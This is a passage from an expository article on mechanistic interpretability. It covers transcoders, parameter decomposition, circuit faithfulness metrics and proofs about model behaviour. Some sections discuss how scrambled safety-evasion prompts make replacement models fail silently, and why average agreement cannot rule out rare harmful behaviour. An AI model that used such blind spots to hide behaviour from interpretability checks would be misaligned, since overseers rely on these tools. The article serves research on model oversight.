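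A network with 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to turn into a lookup table, and the researchers acknowledge that doing the same for a language model may be infeasible. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence from language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution built up evenly across the layers.

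The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license, at the point where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, plus a little license-specific memorization. The general features became active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license that Gemma could not have memorized. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorization.

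The interventions are good evidence that the original network uses something like these verb features, because they changed its behaviour on unseen text. They don't show which graph is right overall. The researchers point out that some of the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so some of the disagreement may be due to differences in training rather than the cross-layer design.

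One proposed remedy is to change the sparsity penalty, which currently depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vector. A feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers has a vector only $\sqrt{16}=4$ times as long as one that writes to a single layer. Penalizing each layer's decoder separately would raise the factor to 16, making the penalty proportional to the number of layers. The researchers had not yet tried this, but a reader who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. That would rule out the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip a step within its range.

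### Features that copy single neurons

The derivatives that distinguish the mechanisms in Olah's example can also be measured in large models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they approximate. They started from a finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that MLP neurons describe a computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If so, it is unclear what transcoders contribute.

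Many transcoder features were near copies of neurons. Each neuron in these models can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two cases as separate units, each with an input and an output direction. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single unit. They found such features in all 13 public transcoders they examined, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Neuron features are rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of the dictionary ranged from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations.

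To compare Jacobians, they used the cosine similarity between two matrices,

$$\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

which is 1 if the matrices are equal up to a positive factor. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so it is possible to calculate the agreement for any subset of features. In Gemma 3 4B, the agreement was about 0.3 for all features together and about the same for the neuron features alone. For the remaining features, it was about 0.05. Simply keeping the most active neurons, without any training, did as well as the whole transcoder or better in late layers.

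A score of 0.3 is hard to judge in isolation. It is far above the near-zero value expected for unrelated matrices of this size and well below 1, but by Olah's argument about superposition, a good transcoder shouldn't reach 1. The contrast between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative. The comparison arguably favours neuron features by design, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. A feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of the terms, while a feature that combines many neurons resembles each of them only weakly. But if the features that combine neurons captured real structure in the MLP, their sum should still resemble the Jacobian, and it hardly does.

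Neuron features were also the ones most likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder again from a different random start. They counted a feature as shared if the other run contained one with similar input and output directions. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 20,480 units when positive and negative activations count separately:

| Features in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Shared and also a neuron feature |
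|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared features. In the largest dictionary, about 98% of features had no close match in the other run. Neuron features made up most of the shared features in the smaller dictionaries but slightly less than half in the largest, so other kinds of stable features exist.

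Part of the instability comes from features that training hardly changes. In TopK transcoders, the input directions of features that don't copy neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while those of features that do copy neurons no longer resembled theirs. In the one JumpReLU transcoder examined, most active features of both kinds had moved away from their starting directions. When training started from neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with some resemblance to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. Training can therefore produce very different dictionaries for the same layer with similar training loss, depending partly on the starting point.

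An intervention on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B is evidence that neuron features matter. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons. Removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features that write to the same directions had no strong effect.

The remaining features can still be easy to interpret. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, a transcoder feature activated most strongly on that phrase, while single neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the transcoder combined two to four neurons, each with several meanings, into a clean feature for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents such features. A phrase detector may describe the text correctly without corresponding to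 any unit the MLP uses.

They acknowledge that, apart from a few case studies, they compared derivatives rather than responses to larger interventions, and that nearly all their evidence concerns per-layer transcoders. In two small CLTs, they found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that cross-layer connections may be unfaithful. This fits the XOR example, but a feature that correctly summarized what neurons in several layers do together would also not resemble any single neuron.

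### Taking the weights apart

All these problems arise because a transcoder is a new function that people fit to the original's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid fitting a new function by splitting the original's own weights into pieces. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a leftover:

$$W=\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

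Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A second network, trained alongside the decomposition, estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully). Each subcomponent is then multiplied by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and the output should stay nearly the same whichever factors are chosen. A fully necessary subcomponent therefore has to stay at full strength, while one that is not necessary at all can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The leftover is treated as unnecessary at every token.

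Allowing every combination makes the test much stricter than removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts together, because it also detects parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only removed together. Removing only one changes the logit by 1, so the stricter test counts both as part of the mechanism.

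There are far too many combinations to try, so the training loss samples them in two ways and adds three other terms:

- *Adversarial reconstruction* searches for the allowed factors that change the output most, and penalizes the resulting KL divergence.
- *Stochastic reconstruction* penalizes the divergence for randomly drawn factors.
- *Importance minimality* keeps the numbers $g_c$ small, so that each token needs few subcomponents.
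- *Frequency minimality* adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one piece.
- *The leftover penalty* keeps $\Delta$ small.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the same small four-layer model they tested transcoders on. Unlike a transcoder, the method handles attention the same way it handles MLPs, and some of the subcomponents it found span several attention heads. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were necessary at each token.

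With all subcomponents at full strength and the leftover removed, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.84 with random factors and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the necessary subcomponents remained. Training a model with 82%, 27% and 8–12% of the original's compute, respectively, would give the same losses. The short list of necessary subcomponents therefore leaves out a noticeable amount of what the model can do.

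The adversarial results depend on how long the search runs. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimizing the factors, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, removing supposedly unnecessary parts makes the model far worse than this uniform model, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

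Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, but add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. One reason may be that many negligible effects can add up. Suppose that 9,800 unnecessary subcomponents each move some logit by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing a random subset would typically change the logit by less than 0.1, but an adversary that removed only those pushing it up would lower it by 4.9. To withstand such an attack, the decomposition would have to count thousands of negligible subcomponents as necessary on every token, which would make the explanation long. However, a decomposition that missed real mechanisms could also fail this way, so a large divergence after a long search is a reason to check which subcomponents the adversary removed.

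## Is a replacement that is right on average good enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition held up when its supposedly unnecessary parts were scaled by random factors, but failed when the factors came from a long search for the most damaging ones. Which result matters more depends on the replacement's purpose, which may be to explain one output, describe a behaviour over many prompts, or rule out a rare behaviour.

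### What average agreement supports

An average limits how often large errors can occur. If the KL divergence between replacement and original averages 0.1, it can reach 1 on at most 10% of prompts, since a larger share would push the average above 0.1. For a single output, this only limits the probability of a large error, and only if the prompt resembles the test prompts. People often investigate an output because it is strange, which makes a large error more likely. They can also run both networks on that prompt and compare the outputs directly, and then the average adds little.

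An average is the right kind of evidence for explaining a behaviour over many prompts, provided it measures the same quantity on the same kind of prompt. But it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has a simple description. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so an explanation of one of these completions may not apply to the others.

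High average agreement is almost no evidence that a replacement matches the original on rare behaviour. If the original does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000, a replacement that never does it can still agree with the original on 99.999% of prompts. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 random prompts, because $n$ prompts without a failure only show that the rate is below about $3/n$. Researchers could run those prompts through the original and would not need a replacement.

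A replacement would help more if its features revealed a rare behaviour before any prompt triggered it. But attribution graphs show only active features, and those behind a rare behaviour are inactive most of the time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so explaining an invented answer means explaining why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", a method that works when someone already suspects what to compare.

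### When errors cancel

Suppose a replacement estimates how much a group of features raises the logit for a refusal, and its estimate is off by 0.5 on each of 400 prompts. If the sign of each error is an independent coin flip, the average over all prompts is typically off by $0.5/\sqrt{400}=0.025$. If the estimate is 0.5 too high every time, the average is also 0.5 too high, and averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce the error. A test that measures only the size of each error gives the same result in both cases.

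Real errors probably lie between these extremes. If any two prompts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ and each error has a typical size of $\sigma$, the average over $N$ prompts has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}} .$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 prompts give an error of 0.16 instead of 0.025. About ten independent prompts would give the same error, and adding any number of prompts with the same correlation would barely reduce it.

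Unbiased errors also cancel only in quantities that depend on them linearly. With two possible tokens and a logit lead of 3, the leading token has a probability of 95.3%. Errors of $+1$ and $-1$ in the lead change this to 98.2% and 88.1%, which average 93.1%. The distortion is much worse for rare outputs. A token whose logit trails by 10 has a probability of about 0.0045%. If errors of $+3$ and $-3$ are equally common, the replacement gives it ten times that probability on average.

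### Faithful on familiar data, wrong on new data

A replacement that is right on average over one distribution of prompts can still fail on other prompts that the original handles well. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine this attention by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most on 1,000 training sequences.

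On new sequences with familiar bracket structures, the simplified model needed only four directions to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a simplified model with eight directions got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar structures and deeper nesting.

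Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original and so would have hidden some of the original's mistakes.

The likely cause is that the directions with the most variance carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, while generalization needs finer detail. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly with two directions kept, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

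Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because brackets in human-written code come with other clues.

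These models are small, and keeping a few directions of an attention head is cruder than training a transcoder, so we can't infer from these results how much worse a good transcoder does on new data. But the usual training loss for transcoders also puts little weight on anything that contributes little variance, so the same problem could occur.

The scrambled request for malware, where error nodes hid the origin of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, may be an example. The error nodes don't surprise Ameisen and colleagues, because the prompt is far from typical text. A replacement could fail on every such prompt without visibly changing its average score. People trying to get around a model's safety training often write this way, so the average can hide failures that matter a great deal for safety. Error nodes at least show that something is missing from the explanation. A full replacement model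 has no error nodes, so it would give an answer without that warning.

### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers have been averaging for longer in work on circuits, the sets of components that they hold responsible for a behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it (overwrite those activations with uninformative values) and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The best-studied circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. Its discoverers reported 87%.

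Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of this test. They overwrote activations with either an average over other prompts or the values from a single other prompt. They did this for whole components or for single connections between them, and at all tokens or only at those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

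The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so averaging the leads first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. In the real data, the middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they advise testing the worst case as well.

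The outliers now look less alarming. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extreme scores usually occur where the full model rates the two answers almost equally, so the score's denominator is close to zero. If the gap between the two answers is 0.01 in the full model and 0.2 in the circuit, the score is 2,000%, although the gaps differ by only 0.19. In their data, this difference tended to be smaller on such prompts than on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. Resampling the test prompts typically moved a score by 5.6 points, but by about 122 points in one task where the denominator was nearly zero.

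Other kinds of instability are harder to dismiss. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes variation caused by a limited sample of prompts from variation caused by researchers' choices, such as how they corrupt the input. More data reduces only the first. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because it had been compiled rather than trained. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information and breaks the model, while copying its value from another prompt changes nothing, since positions are the same in every prompt. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

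Wording can also change which circuit a model uses. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested how GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. A circuit averaged over both groups may not describe what the model does in either. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into the model to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because there are too many ways to phrase it. That may be too pessimistic, since a few circuits might cover most phrasings, but an average score can't show how many circuits there are.

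### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The strictest alternative to an average is a proof. Anyone can prove a model's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them, but that quickly becomes too expensive. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of the model to shorten the proof:

1. Split the computation into a part that the explanation covers and a leftover.
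2. Group the inputs that the explained part treats alike, and calculate the smallest lead that it gives the right answer in each group.
3. Find a limit on how much the leftover could reduce that lead, assuming the worst.
4. Count the inputs whose lead is larger than this limit. Their share is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy.

Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 5 on 90% of inputs and a lead of 1 on the rest. If we can prove that the leftover reduces a lead by at most 2, we can guarantee 90% accuracy. If the lowest limit we can prove is 6, we can't guarantee any accuracy, even if the leftover never actually reduces a lead by more than 0.1.

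They tried this on 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to. The proofs use more or less of this explanation:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
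| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the matrices, with a careful limit on the leftover | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder limit | 0.0003% | $2^{22}$ |

The second proof's guarantee is less than five percentage points lower than the first's, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations. The last one covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the differences come entirely from what each proof can establish about them. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. We can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation without choosing an ablation, because the proof assumes the worst one.

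### Why unexplained noise ruins the guarantee

The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices, and one direction dominates the result, with a singular value about 620 times the next largest. Replacing the whole product with that direction causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combine as badly as possible, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors don't combine that way, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

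Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches a proof for a language model with a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features reconstruct the activations at many layers at once. The limit on the error at layer $\ell$ is

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\tau_\ell ,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can stretch any difference, on any input, and $\tau_\ell$ limits the new error. This is the recursion for the gap between two residual streams with the worst case assumed at every layer, which greatly overstated growth in Farid's measurements. It is no surprise, then, that the crosscoder proof guarantees nothing for a whole model, although it does give a usable limit for a single MLP layer.

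Better training can reduce the new errors. Some arise because several features feed the same neuron, and a short proof can't cover every combination. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the input to a neuron. A penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. At one strength of the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

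Another option is to prove a narrower guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but none outside the region. Attribution graphs for language models have no comparable guarantee. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they don't use a bound on the transcoder's error to bound the error in the attributions.

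### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst case and asking what the noise would typically do. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a rule for this. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if a connection turns up.

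The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ and $x+2$ are prime independently, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raises this estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence also predicts about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even. The assumption gives no way to detect this error before someone notices the connection.

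The same rule can estimate a network's average output from its weights. The simplest version tracks only the mean of each intermediate value and treats the values as independent. For a standard normal variable $z$, it estimates the mean of $z^2$ as 0 instead of 1, because it treats $z$ as independent of itself. Tracking covariances as well corrects this error. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) also tracks higher-order relationships between neurons. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates in some cases had less than a hundredth of the mean squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

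That is encouraging for ruling out rare behaviour, but these networks are untrained. Their weights are independent random numbers, so the presumption of independence has the best possible chance of success. Training creates dependencies between weights, and an estimation method has to find the ones that matter.

### Are reconstruction errors independent?

For averaging to cancel a replacement model's errors, the errors would have to be independent in several respects. They are clearly not independent of the activations, since Engels and colleagues could often use the activations to predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error. They don't seem independent across prompts either, since dictionaries of different sizes fail on much the same tokens. Averages over similar prompts will therefore contain some shared bias.

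The assumption that errors in different layers are independent has better support. When Bushnaq and colleagues combined separately trained transcoders, the total increase in loss was close to the sum of the increases from each one alone. But this result is an average over ordinary text, and errors that hardly interact on average can still reinforce each other on particular prompts. Transcoders trained only on clean inputs did much worse once errors could spread from one to the next, so in a full replacement the later errors can depend heavily on the earlier ones.

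How much a modest correlation matters depends on the use. Suppose 17 replaced MLPs each shift the lead of the top token by a typical 0.2, with errors that follow a bell curve. If they are independent, the total shift is typically 0.82. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.99. The table gives the chance that the errors cost the token its lead:

| Lead in the original | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
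|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.00006% | 2.2% |

A proof that limited each error to 0.6 could rule out a change only for leads above 10.2, so the estimate that assumes independent errors is far more informative than the worst case. That estimate is off by only a factor of three for narrow leads, but at a lead of 4 it is too low by a factor of about 36,000. Measuring the correlations between errors would help, and it is easy to do by running the original on many prompts, recording each layer's reconstruction error, carrying it to the logits with the Jacobian, and comparing the results across layers. The measurements would have to use the kind of prompt in question, because correlations found on ordinary text may not hold for a scrambled request.
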